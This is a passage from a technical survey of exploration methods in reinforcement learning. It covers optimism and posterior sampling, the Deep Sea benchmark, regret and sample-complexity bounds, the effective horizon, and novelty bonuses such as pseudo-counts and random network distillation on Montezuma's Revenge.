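where V_{h+1}(s) is the largest of the values Q_{h+1}(s, a). The learner takes the action with the highest Q at every step of the episode, then updates its counts. Because V_{h+1} already includes the bonuses for later steps, a rarely tried street at the 20th junction raises the value of the streets that lead to it.

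In the simplest version, the bonus after n trials of an action is of order H/√n when each reward is at most 1, because a mistake about where the action leads can affect up to H later rewards. A refined bonus uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. If every place a street may lead to is about equally good, the robot doesn't need to know exactly how often the street leads to each. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, this refinement removes a factor of √H from the regret guarantee and brings it within logarithmic factors of the lower bound.

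Posterior sampling is Thompson sampling applied to whole MDPs. The learner draws one possible MDP before each episode and follows the optimal policy for that MDP for the whole episode. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the last junction leading to a customer and to it leading nowhere, and driving there carries a small penalty. With one draw per episode, it heads for the last junction about half the time. If it made a new draw at each of 20 junctions, it would need 20 favourable draws in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. Osband and colleagues point out that a method from 1998 fails to explore deeply because it draws new values at every step.

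### Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues designed a task called Deep Sea to separate deep exploration from other kinds. The agent starts in the top left cell of a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. Which of its two actions moves it right varies from cell to cell, and the agent has to learn this. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. The agent can open it only by going right N times. Each move right along the diagonal reduces the total reward by 0.01/N, so the best possible total is 0.99 if the chest holds treasure and 0 if it holds a bomb.

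The small penalty for going right makes Deep Sea harder than the lock for many methods. A learner that only exploits has no reason to go to the chest, because the treasure and the bomb cancel out on average, leaving only the penalty. A learner that explores only for immediate information stops going right once it knows what both actions do in the first cell. An optimistic learner assumes the chest holds treasure, so it goes right wherever it knows how. It learns what the actions do in at least one more diagonal cell per episode and reaches the chest within N episodes. If the chest holds a bomb, the learner finds out by setting it off. Posterior sampling draws "treasure" about half the time, so it takes about twice as long to reach the chest.

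| Method | Expected episodes to learn | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation only | may never learn | – | – |
| Immediate information only | may never learn | – | – |
| Random actions (ε-greedy, softmax) | order of 2^N | about a million | about 10^15 |
| Optimism | at most N | 20 | 50 |
| Posterior sampling | at most about 2N | 40 | 100 |

These figures come from an analysis in which the agent knows the layout and has to learn only what its actions do and what the chest contains. Osband and colleagues also ran simulations with more general learners. Their own method, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), adds random noise to the recorded rewards and fits its value estimates to the result. The noise has a large effect where there is little data, so the learner sometimes overestimates an action it has rarely tried and tries it. With N = 10, posterior sampling had the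 lowest average regret over five runs with treasure and five with a bomb, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2, an optimistic method.

They then measured how learning time grew with the size of the grid, counting episodes until the average regret per episode fell below 0.5. Their theory suggested growth of about N^5 for RLSVI and N^7 for UCRL2, and the measurements largely matched. At N = 20, N^5 is 3.2 million, which is more than 2^20, so the advantage over random actions comes from larger grids or smaller constants. When RLSVI represented values as a weighted sum of a few features instead of separately for every cell, its learning time grew only roughly as N². At N = 50, it then learned in a tiny fraction of the 10^15 episodes that random actions would need just to reach the chest.

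That result depends on good features, which Osband and colleagues had chosen so that some weighting of them gave exactly the right values. When they distorted the features, RLSVI still worked despite moderate errors but failed with severe ones. In a version of Deep Sea with noisy rewards, the learner could settle early on a policy that never opened the chest if RLSVI added too little noise, whereas adding too much only slowed learning.

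Neural networks can also explore deeply if their training preserves some uncertainty. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) tested several methods on a 20 × 20 Deep Sea whose chest always held treasure. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, never found the treasure in ten runs of 10,000 episodes. An ensemble of 20 networks, a common way to approximate posterior sampling, needed 5,210 episodes on average to settle on the best policy. Vashishtha's method needed 602 with a single network. On a 50 × 50 grid, it needed about 1,925 with a larger network.

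The method trains its network on real experience mixed with invented transitions that carry random rewards between 0 and 1, then keeps the network fixed for an episode. Without the invented transitions it failed in all ten runs, because resampling experience that contains no treasure gives the learner no reason to expect any. Thousands of unrewarded steps could also outweigh the invented ones, so the method weights each real step by how much it differs from the network's prediction. The result comes from one independent researcher. The invented transitions also rely on a complete list of the cells and the correct maximum reward, which the learner might not have in an unfamiliar environment.

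### How the number of episodes grows

The lock and Deep Sea are unusually predictable tasks. For MDPs in general, a learner also has to repeat trials to average out chance. In 2025 Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, established how much regret the best possible learner must accept on the hardest MDP of a given size. K again stands for the number of episodes. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode can earn up to H, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step to the next. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is

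min{√(SAH³K), HK}.

The optimistic algorithm MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) achieves this, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better. To find an ε-optimal policy, the learner needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. With one state and one step, the regret reduces to √(AK), the worst-case limit for a bandit with A options and K trials.

HK is the most that any method can lose in K episodes, and it is the smaller of the two terms until K reaches SAH. With 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, that is 4,000 episodes, and no method can guarantee much progress on the hardest MDPs of this size before then. Earlier algorithms could be far from optimal for much longer. UCBVI's guarantee matches the lower bound only after about S³AH³ episodes, or 16 billion in this example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues achieved a guarantee that matches it from the first episode.

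The two formulas give the effect of each doubling, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Change | Episodes needed for an ε-optimal policy | Regret once K is above SAH |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many states | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Twice as many actions | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Twice the horizon | × 8 | × 2.8 |
| Half the tolerance ε | × 4 | not applicable |
| Twice as many episodes | not applicable | × 1.4 |

By this measure, increasing the horizon H raises the amount of experience needed far more than increasing any other dimension. Doubling H requires 8 times as many episodes, each twice as long, so the number of individual steps grows by a factor of 16.

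Many tasks are easier than the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also show that when an MDP has almost no randomness, MVP's regret is at most on the order of SAH², however long it runs. The combination lock is one such task. Once the robot has found the correct streets, it has no noise to average out and no reason to keep testing the others.

Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, seem to contradict the cube of H. An earlier version of MVP has regret of order √(SAK) + S²A in their setting, and H appears only inside logarithms. For a small tolerance it needs about SA/ε² episodes, the same as for a set of S separate bandits with A options each. The two results use different assumptions about rewards and transitions, and together these account for all three powers of H:

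| Assumptions | Episodes needed for small ε | Effect of doubling H |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward at most 1; transitions may vary by step | SAH³/ε² | × 8 |
| Total reward at most 1; transitions may vary by step | SAH/ε² | × 2 |
| Total reward at most 1; same transitions at every step | SA/ε² | almost none |

Two powers of H come from the scale of the rewards. If every step can give a reward of 1, the maximum total is H, so a fixed ε becomes a stricter requirement as episodes get longer. A shortfall of 1 is 5 per cent of the maximum when H is 20 and 2.5 per cent when H is 40. If the total is at most 1, as in any task that gives a single reward on completion, ε is the same fraction of the maximum for every H. Dividing rewards by H therefore divides the required number of episodes by H² at the same numerical ε.

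The third power comes from transitions that change with the step. If the bridge behaves differently at each of 20 steps, the robot has to learn 20 sets of probabilities for it, as if the town had 20 times as many states. The robot can learn about all 20 steps from each crossing if the bridge always behaves the same way, so a longer episode also supplies more data. Zhang, Ji and Du note that the extra √H in regret is unavoidable when transitions vary with the step.

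A 2018 conjecture held that learning would need at least SAH/ε² episodes, which grows linearly with the horizon H, even when the total reward is limited to 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) refuted it with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only logarithmically with H. But that algorithm takes exponential computing time, and its bound of S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes grows much faster with S, A and 1/ε. MVP was the first algorithm to achieve logarithmic growth in H with a practical amount of computation.

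A longer combination lock still takes more episodes to learn. Each added junction adds a state, so doubling the lock's length roughly doubles the number of states and therefore SA/ε². A longer horizon adds almost no episodes only when the extra steps pass through the same states as before. The bounds also apply only to learners that plan their exploration. Random play still takes A^H episodes to solve the lock, even though the total reward is at most 1.

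### Exploring before the reward is known

A learner may have to explore before it is given a goal. The robot might map the town before it has any customers, or its designers might expect to revise the reward several times before it behaves as they want. Jin and colleagues studied this as reward-free exploration, in which the learner first runs episodes without seeing any reward. It must then produce an ε-optimal policy for any reward function it is given, without collecting more data.

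For each state and each step, their algorithm creates its own reward, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find policies that reach the state at that step. Next, it runs episodes with policies picked at random from this collection and uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities. Once it is given a real reward function, it plans with these estimates. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect the value of any policy.

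The algorithm needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small. Jin and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². If the reward is known from the start and the transitions are the same at every step, the minimum is on the order of SAH²/ε². Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the minimum number of episodes by about S, which is 100 in a town with 100 states.

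The extra factor arises because the learner has to know more about each action. If the reward is fixed, it needs only the average value of the states an action leads to, which is a single number. To be ready for any reward, it needs the probability of reaching each state, and there can be S of them. In the proof of the lower bound, each action leads to many states with nearly equal probabilities. The reward function determines which small deviations from equality matter, so the learner has to measure them all.

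Reward-free exploration can still require less data overall if many reward functions will follow. Ignoring powers of H, it needs about as much data as learning from scratch for S separate reward functions, and the same data can then be reused for any number of them. The lower bound assumes that the learner must prepare for every possible reward function. Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor of S remains when the learner only has to prepare for a small set fixed in advance.

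## Large problems: when structure decides the cost

A large task doesn't always need a lot of exploration, even though the guarantees for E3, R-max and later methods grow with the number of states. Two tasks with the same number of states, actions and steps can differ by a factor of tens of thousands in how much exploration they need, depending on how much the learner finds out from each episode.

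### A lock with hidden positions

In a variant of the combination lock with 20 junctions and two streets at each, there are no signs and all the junctions look alike. A wrong street leads into side streets that look just like the right ones, instead of sending the robot back to the depot. After making 20 choices, the robot learns only whether the parcel arrived.

A failed trip rules out one of the 1,048,576 sequences of streets and gives no hint about the others, so the robot can do no better than try them one by one. That takes about 524,000 episodes on average, compared with at most 21 when there are signs.

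Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove a general version in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. For any learning algorithm, there is a deterministic task with A actions and H steps on which it needs about A^H/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy. The learner in their theorem sees its state at every step, but this doesn't help because each sequence of actions can lead to a different state, which shows only what the learner has already done. The robot in the unsigned town could also treat the list of streets it has taken as its state. It would then have about two million states, and R-max's guarantee, which is polynomial in the number of states, would be exponential in the number of junctions.

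Suppose instead that the reward at the end of each trip is the number of correct streets the robot took before its first mistake. The task still has two million states, and the robot still gets no feedback until the end of the trip. But it can now tell from each failure which junction it got wrong, so it again needs at most 21 episodes. The more informative reward makes the search about 25,000 times shorter.

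### Generalising from features

In most large tasks, an agent can use experience in one state to estimate the values of others. Function approximation does this by replacing the table of values with a formula. The robot might estimate a street's value as a weighted sum of three features: the distance left to the customer, the number of traffic lights ahead and the minutes remaining. It then has only three weights to learn, and each trip improves its estimates for streets it has never seen.

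With d features, the assumption is that the best achievable value of taking action a in state s is exactly

Q*(s, a) = θ_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a),

where the learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights θ. Theorists hoped that the number of episodes would then depend on d and H and not on the number of states. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, report that Weisz and colleagues disproved this in 2020, using tasks with a huge number of actions. In those tasks the gaps between actions could be extremely small, so Wang and colleagues asked whether large gaps would help. They do only if the learner can start a trial from any state it likes:

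| Gap between the best action and the others | Learner can start from any state | Learner must start each episode from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | exponential | exponential |
| At least a fixed constant | polynomial | exponential |

In their example, one of m actions is best, and m grows exponentially with d. Any other action ends the episode with probability at least 1/2, and its reward before the last step doesn't depend on which action is best. The learner therefore learns nothing about the best action unless it picks that action by chance or reaches the last step. Without picking the best action, it reaches the last step of a 20-step episode at most about once in 524,000 attempts. If it could start at the last step, it could learn all the weights from about d measurements there.

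The proof requires very many actions, so it does not apply to a robot choosing between two streets. With the proof's constants, a million actions would require about 4,000 features.

Assuming only that the best values are linear is too weak because it leaves the transitions almost unrestricted. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Each backward step of value iteration then produces another weighted sum of the same features, so the learner can generalise at every stage. Directed exploration then needs on the order of H²d²/ε² steps when the total reward is at most 1, regardless of the number of states, according to *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

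Weaker conditions can also be enough. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues allow the backward calculation to produce a function that is only close to a weighted sum, provided the feature space is sufficiently "explorable". Wang and colleagues keep their original assumptions, including the minimum gap, and also limit how unevenly a policy's losses can be spread across states. This rules out policies that do well almost everywhere but lose nearly everything in a few rare states.

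### A general measure

The Bellman–eluder dimension measures what these cases have in common. A learner can check an estimated value against the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next state. The average discrepancy is the Bellman error, which is zero everywhere if the estimates are right. Estimates that pass this check on all past data may still fail it somewhere new. The dimension, D, is roughly the length of the longest list of policies in which each policy can expose a sizeable error in some estimate that fits the results of all the earlier policies.

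Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, use the following property of D. Suppose that the learner's estimates before each episode fit the past well enough that their squared errors on all earlier policies add up to at most β. Over k episodes, the errors on the new policies then add up to at most about

√(D·β·k).

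After k episodes, the average error per episode is √(Dβ/k), which falls below ε once k reaches about Dβ/ε². For an optimistic learner, small errors also mean small losses, as with UCB1.

If three weights determine every value, about three independent measurements are enough to determine the weights, so D is about 3. If every action in every state has its own table entry, D is at most about SA. In the lock with hidden positions, the estimate that a particular untried sequence delivers the parcel is consistent with every earlier failure but almost always wrong. Each new sequence can expose another such error, so D is about a million.

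An algorithm called GOLF uses this idea by keeping every value function that fits the data and following the one that predicts the highest reward. Its guarantee holds only if the backward calculation never leaves the learner's set of candidate functions, a condition that Wang and colleagues' example doesn't meet. Xu and colleagues note that GOLF's search is computationally intractable. Most practical systems explore at random instead.

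### When random exploration is enough

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, studied a learner that acts completely at random for a fixed number of steps and then switches to the best policy it can compute. It succeeds if the random phase covers the task. They define the covering length as the number of steps a random walk needs to take every action in every state at least once, with probability at least 1/2. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most on the order of

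(A/λ) × (sum over all states s of 1/φ(s)),

where φ(s) is the fraction of time the walk spends in state s in the long run. The number λ is small if the walk has a bottleneck, such as a single narrow door between two large rooms.

Suppose a town has 100 junctions in a square grid, all streets run both ways, and a robot that tries to drive off the edge stays where it is. A robot that moves at random spends 1 per cent of its time at each junction, so the sum is 10,000. In the ordinary combination lock, a robot that moves at random spends about a millionth of its time at the last junction, even though a robot that knew the way could get there in 19 moves. A short distance between states therefore does not make random exploration efficient.

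The grid town has what Liu and Brunskill call locally symmetric actions. For every action that leads from one state to another, a matching action leads back with the same probability. This prevents φ from being exponentially small anywhere. Many grid worlds have this property, and Liu and Brunskill argue that the video game *Pong* roughly has it too, although they ignore the ball's speed. Learners that explore randomly do well at *Pong*. They do badly at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where death returns the player to the start, as the ring road does in the lock.

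### The effective horizon

Covering every state is often unnecessary. In the town without signs, when the reward is the number of correct streets, a robot can learn the best route after seeing only a tiny fraction of the two million states. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan looked for a measure that reflects this.

They began with the average total reward when an agent takes a particular action and then acts at random until the end of the episode. In some tasks, the action with the highest average is always the optimal one. A learner can then find the best policy by watching random play. Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), generalises this by looking k actions ahead:

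1. For every sequence of k actions, GORP runs m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random, and averages the total reward.
2. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
3. It repeats this from the next step, replaying the actions it has kept, until it has chosen all H actions.

There are A^k sequences to test at each of H steps, and every episode is H steps long, so GORP uses H² × A^k × m steps in total. This equals H² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon, E, is the smallest exponent that works:

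E = the minimum over k of (k + log_A m_k),

where m_k is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. Suppose there are three streets at each of 20 junctions and GORP does best with k = 2 and m = 27. Then E = 2 + 3 = 5, and GORP uses 97,200 steps. Exhaustive search would need about 35 billion.

E is small in the unsigned town where the reward counts correct streets. With two streets at each junction, taking the correct first street and then driving at random earns just under 2 on average, while taking the wrong one earns nothing. E is close to the full horizon in the lock that gives a reward only on delivery. Restoring the signs does not change this, because GORP acts at random regardless of what it observes. E therefore measures how hard a task is for random exploration, and a task with a large E can still be easy for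 R-max.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks with complete tables of states, rewards and transitions. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. The tasks have up to tens of millions of states and last between 10 and 200 steps, and some were shortened to keep the tables manageable. The team trained two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks, on each task for five million steps. The deep Q-network (DQN) found an optimal policy in 117 tasks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected, found one in 95.

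In 104 of the 155 tasks, choosing the action with the best average return under random play was optimal. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51. The table compares several predictors of the number of steps PPO needed. The planning-window bound ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps.

| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical error factor | Success or failure predicted correctly |
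|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Bound for directed exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| Steps DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The effective horizon ranks the tasks by difficulty for PPO about as well as DQN's actual results do. Its advantage in predicting success is less consistent. For DQN, the effective horizon predicts correctly for 86 per cent of tasks and the covering length for 85 per cent, while always predicting success would be right for 75 per cent. For PPO, always predicting success would be right for 61 per cent.

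Laidlaw and colleagues also added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid tasks without changing the best policy, and compared the predicted change in difficulty with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The main practical limitation is that computing E requires the complete table of the task, which nobody has for a new problem.

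GORP also needs a deterministic task, since it learns a fixed list of actions and must return to the same state many times. The 2023 follow-up, by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, defines the effective horizon without GORP, as the minimum over k of

k + log_A(1/Δ_k²).

Here Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best when the learner judges actions by k-step lookahead followed by random play. A^E then contains the factor 1/Δ² familiar from bandits. The SQIRL algorithm replaces GORP's averages with regression, fitting a neural network to the results of random play so that it can estimate values in states it may never see twice. It then uses the fitted values in up to k − 1 rounds of backward calculation.

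Laidlaw and colleagues made the BRIDGE tasks random by having the environment repeat the previous action with a 25 per cent chance at each step. PPO solved 96 of these versions, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This suggests that deep reinforcement learning mostly succeeds where a little lookahead and random play would be enough. But the researchers tuned k and m separately for each task, so they present SQIRL as a tool for explaining the other methods and do not claim that it is as practical.

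### Practising many tasks

Random exploration can also become efficient when the learner practises other tasks at the same time. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that can step forwards or backwards in a long hallway. If the only reward is 20 steps away, an ε-greedy learner may need on the order of 2^20 episodes to find it. Suppose the agent also practises 19 other tasks, with goals at every distance from 1 to 19 steps. Once it has solved the 19-step task, it can reliably walk to that goal, and one random step forwards then takes it to the 20th position.

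Their algorithm needs no information about which task helps with which. For each episode, it picks one task's current policy at random and runs an ε-greedy version of it on the task it is practising. In the hallway, they set the rate of random actions at step h to 1/(h + 1). The policy for the 19-step task then takes 19 steps without a random action with probability 1/20, and acts at random on the next step with probability 1/21. Half of those random actions go forwards, and the algorithm picks this policy one time in 20, so it solves the last task about once in 16,800 episodes of practice on that task.

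This saves episodes only in long hallways. By the same arithmetic, learning all 20 tasks could take about 2.5 million episodes, more than the roughly 1 million (2^20) needed for the farthest goal alone. With 40 tasks, it would take about 73 million, compared with about a trillion for the farthest goal alone.

The general result uses a quantity called the myopic exploration gap. Suppose that some policy would improve the learner's reward on one of its tasks by G, and that neither this policy nor the current one visits any state and action more than c times as often as the learner's exploration does. The gap is the largest value of

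G/√c

over all tasks and all such policies. If a policy would gain 0.5 and c is 100, the gap is at least 0.05. The number of episodes grows as one over the square of the gap, which is at most 400 in this case. For the single hallway task the gap can be as small as 2^(−H/2), whereas with a sufficiently diverse set of tasks it shrinks only polynomially.

This helps explain why curricula, which present tasks in a planned order, can reduce the need for exploration. Xu and colleagues prove that for any deterministic task with a single rewarded goal, some sequence of H practice tasks makes ε-greedy efficient. Each practice task rewards the learner for getting one state further along the best route. The learner then needs on the order of AH² episodes, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two actions (A = 2) and 20 steps (H = 20), that is about 1,500 episodes on average. If nobody knows the right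 order, practising all the tasks together multiplies the number of episodes by at most about the square of the number of tasks.

However, the designer of such a curriculum must already know the states along the best route. In the lock with hidden positions, a designer who rewarded the robot for reaching each intermediate junction would be giving it the information that is hard to find by exploring.

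Xu and colleagues also used PPO to train a simulated two-legged walker to cross obstacles, then tested it on 121 courses. After training on obstacles with heights between 1.3 and 1.6, it mastered 41.6 courses on average over ten runs. It mastered 28.1 after training on heights up to 0.3, and 11.5 after training on heights between 2.6 and 3.0. An established algorithm for choosing training tasks automatically also tended to choose intermediate heights. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of diversity, because the neural network's internal features varied more on courses of intermediate height. But all three training ranges were similarly narrow, so the comparison is better evidence for practising at intermediate difficulty than for practising a wide variety of tasks.

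## Seeking novelty in games and control

R-max and UCBVI both depend on counts of how often the learner has tried each action in each state. In a video game, where the state is the picture on the screen, exactly the same picture seldom comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that the count is therefore nearly always zero and cannot show how new a state is. Researchers have instead looked for measures of novelty that a neural network can compute from any screen and that shrink as the learner sees more screens like it.

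Most of these substitutes enter training as a bonus. The learner maximises

r_ext + β · r_int,

where r_ext (the extrinsic reward) comes from the game, r_int (the intrinsic reward) is the bonus for novelty, and β sets its weight. The principle is the same optimism that justifies UCBVI's bonus, but an estimate of novelty replaces the count.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test became *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) with ε-greedy exploration scored 0 after 200 million frames. That is about 39 days of continuous play at 60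 frames per second.

The main obstacle comes after the first key, though. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that even an agent acting at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. By 2018 several learners without any special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500, but going much further was hard. The scores below are historical, listed by date, and only roughly comparable because some are averages and others come from a single good run.

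### Entropy bonuses

The simplest bonus rewards the policy for being random. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, its entropy there is

H(s) = −(sum over all actions a of π(a|s) ln π(a|s)).

The entropy H(s) is 0 if the policy always takes the same action in state s, and it is highest, at ln A, if all A actions are equally likely. The learner adds τH(s) to its objective, where τ is a weight. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a widely used technique for methods that adjust a policy directly. Bellemare and colleagues note that one such method, A3C (2016), needs an entropy term to produce any sensible results.

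An entropy bonus changes the goal as well as the exploration. In a one-step task, the policy that maximises average reward plus the bonus τH is exactly softmax with temperature τ, so if τ stays fixed, even a fully trained policy still sometimes takes worse actions. Hao and colleagues give gradually lowering τ as one solution.

Entropy also measures only how random the policy is, not what the learner has already seen. In the 20-junction lock, random play has the highest possible entropy, yet it almost never delivers the parcel.

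### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues recovered a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more. If the model simply recorded frequencies, a screen seen N times among n would have ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count

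N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For a screen seen 3 times in 100, ρ is 0.03 and ρ′ is 4/101, so the formula returns 3. A model that generalises can also give a positive count to a screen it has never seen. Suppose a new screen resembles old ones closely enough that the model gives it a probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.02 after training. Its pseudo-count is then 0.98, so the learner treats the screen as if it had appeared about once before.

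The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. The square root matters because an earlier theorem proves that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal learning. Bellemare and colleagues show that the information gained from one more visit is at most 1/N̂, so a learner that earns a bonus only for that immediate gain explores too little.

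Within 50 million frames, a DQN agent using pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms consistently. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, the highest score reported until then.

The method fails when the density model learns at the wrong speed. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the theory requires the model's learning rate to fall over time. If each new screen instead shifts the model by a fixed fraction α, the formula gives N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.01, a room that makes up 1 per cent of all screens then has a pseudo-count of about 1 however often the learner visits it, and its bonus never fades. Bellemare and colleagues also observe that DQN learns much more slowly than their density model, so a bonus may fade too early, before the agent has learned how to reach the place that gave it.

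*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates visit counts without a density model. On every visit to a state, the learner draws +1 or −1 at random, and a network learns to predict the draw from the state. Its best prediction is the average of the past draws for that state. The average of n draws has an expected square of 1/n, so the network's squared output estimates one over the count. The paper reports strong results on *Montezuma's Revenge* but notes that counting is still not the dominant approach in practice.

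### Prediction errors and the noisy TV

Another family of methods measures surprise. The learner trains a model to predict what its action will lead to, and the bonus is the model's error:

r_int = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

Here s′ is the next state, φ turns it into a short list of numerical features, and φ̂ is the prediction. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from 2017, learns its features by training another network to work out which action led from one state to the next. The features therefore tend to leave out anything the agent's actions do not affect, such as drifting clouds.

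Prediction error disappears with practice only if the outcome is predictable. Suppose a model predicts a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, however long the model trains. A learner that earns a bonus for prediction errors can therefore collect it forever by tossing coins or watching television static, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

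Burda and colleagues found a real case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random. At a doorway, the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room, so the agent learned to go back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 on average, while the same kind of learner without a bonus scored 2,497. One remedy is to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error, since predictions of random noise cannot improve. Burda and colleagues consider this approach too computationally demanding at a large scale.

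Prediction errors can also become uninformative when everything changes at once. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), an early test on 14 Atari games, describes a case where the scene changed dramatically and the model could not adapt quickly. Almost every state then earned about the same bonus, so the bonus no longer guided the agent.

### Random network distillation

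Burda and colleagues removed the noise by changing what the network has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a target network f, whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent sees. The bonus for a screen x is

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but the second network predicts it well on familiar kinds of screen and badly on new ones, so the error measures novelty. The target always gives the same output for a given screen, so random events add no error of their own. Television static would still produce endless new screens, and the bonus would fade there only if the second network learned to predict the target's output on static in general.

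RND averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. It used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play, and often found 22 of the 24 rooms. About eight times as much experience raised the average to 10,070. Agents that received only the exploration bonus, without the game's rewards, still found more than half the rooms. In *Pitfall!*, another Atari game with very sparse rewards, RND found no positive rewards.

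The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. To finish the level, the player needs to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that loss, and the agent rarely found the strategy by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles the consequences of short-term choices but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time.

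They also noticed that once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it kept putting itself in danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent also lost little by dying, because its total of future bonuses carried on past "game over". This improved exploration in the game, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that can break.

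RND also has technical weaknesses. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the random target network needs a suitable initialisation, and the bonus disappears as the second network learns to imitate the target everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution.

### Ensembles of value estimates

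An ensemble measures uncertainty by disagreement. The learner trains several value networks on different random samples of its experience. It can then follow one network, chosen at random, for a whole episode, as in posterior sampling, or take the action with the highest

mean of Q(s, a) + λ × standard deviation of Q(s, a),

where both are taken across the ensemble and λ sets the weight of uncertainty. Unlike the bonuses above, this measures doubt about future reward, so a new screen matters only if the networks disagree about what it is worth.

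As in Deep Sea, resampling is not enough when no episode has earned a reward, because every network can learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by adding a different fixed random function to each network. Training makes each network cancel its random function where there is data but not elsewhere, so the networks' predictions still differ for unfamiliar states. Burda and colleagues show that RND is closely related. If the correct value is zero everywhere, cancelling a random function is the same task as imitating one, and RND's error then estimates the variance of an ensemble. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the 2018 method did about as well as pseudo-counts but required training many networks.

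### Returning before exploring

A bonus draws the learner towards new places, but the learner still has to get back to them through many steps, and any random action on the way may kill it. In 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues proposed Go-Explore, which separates the journey from the exploration:

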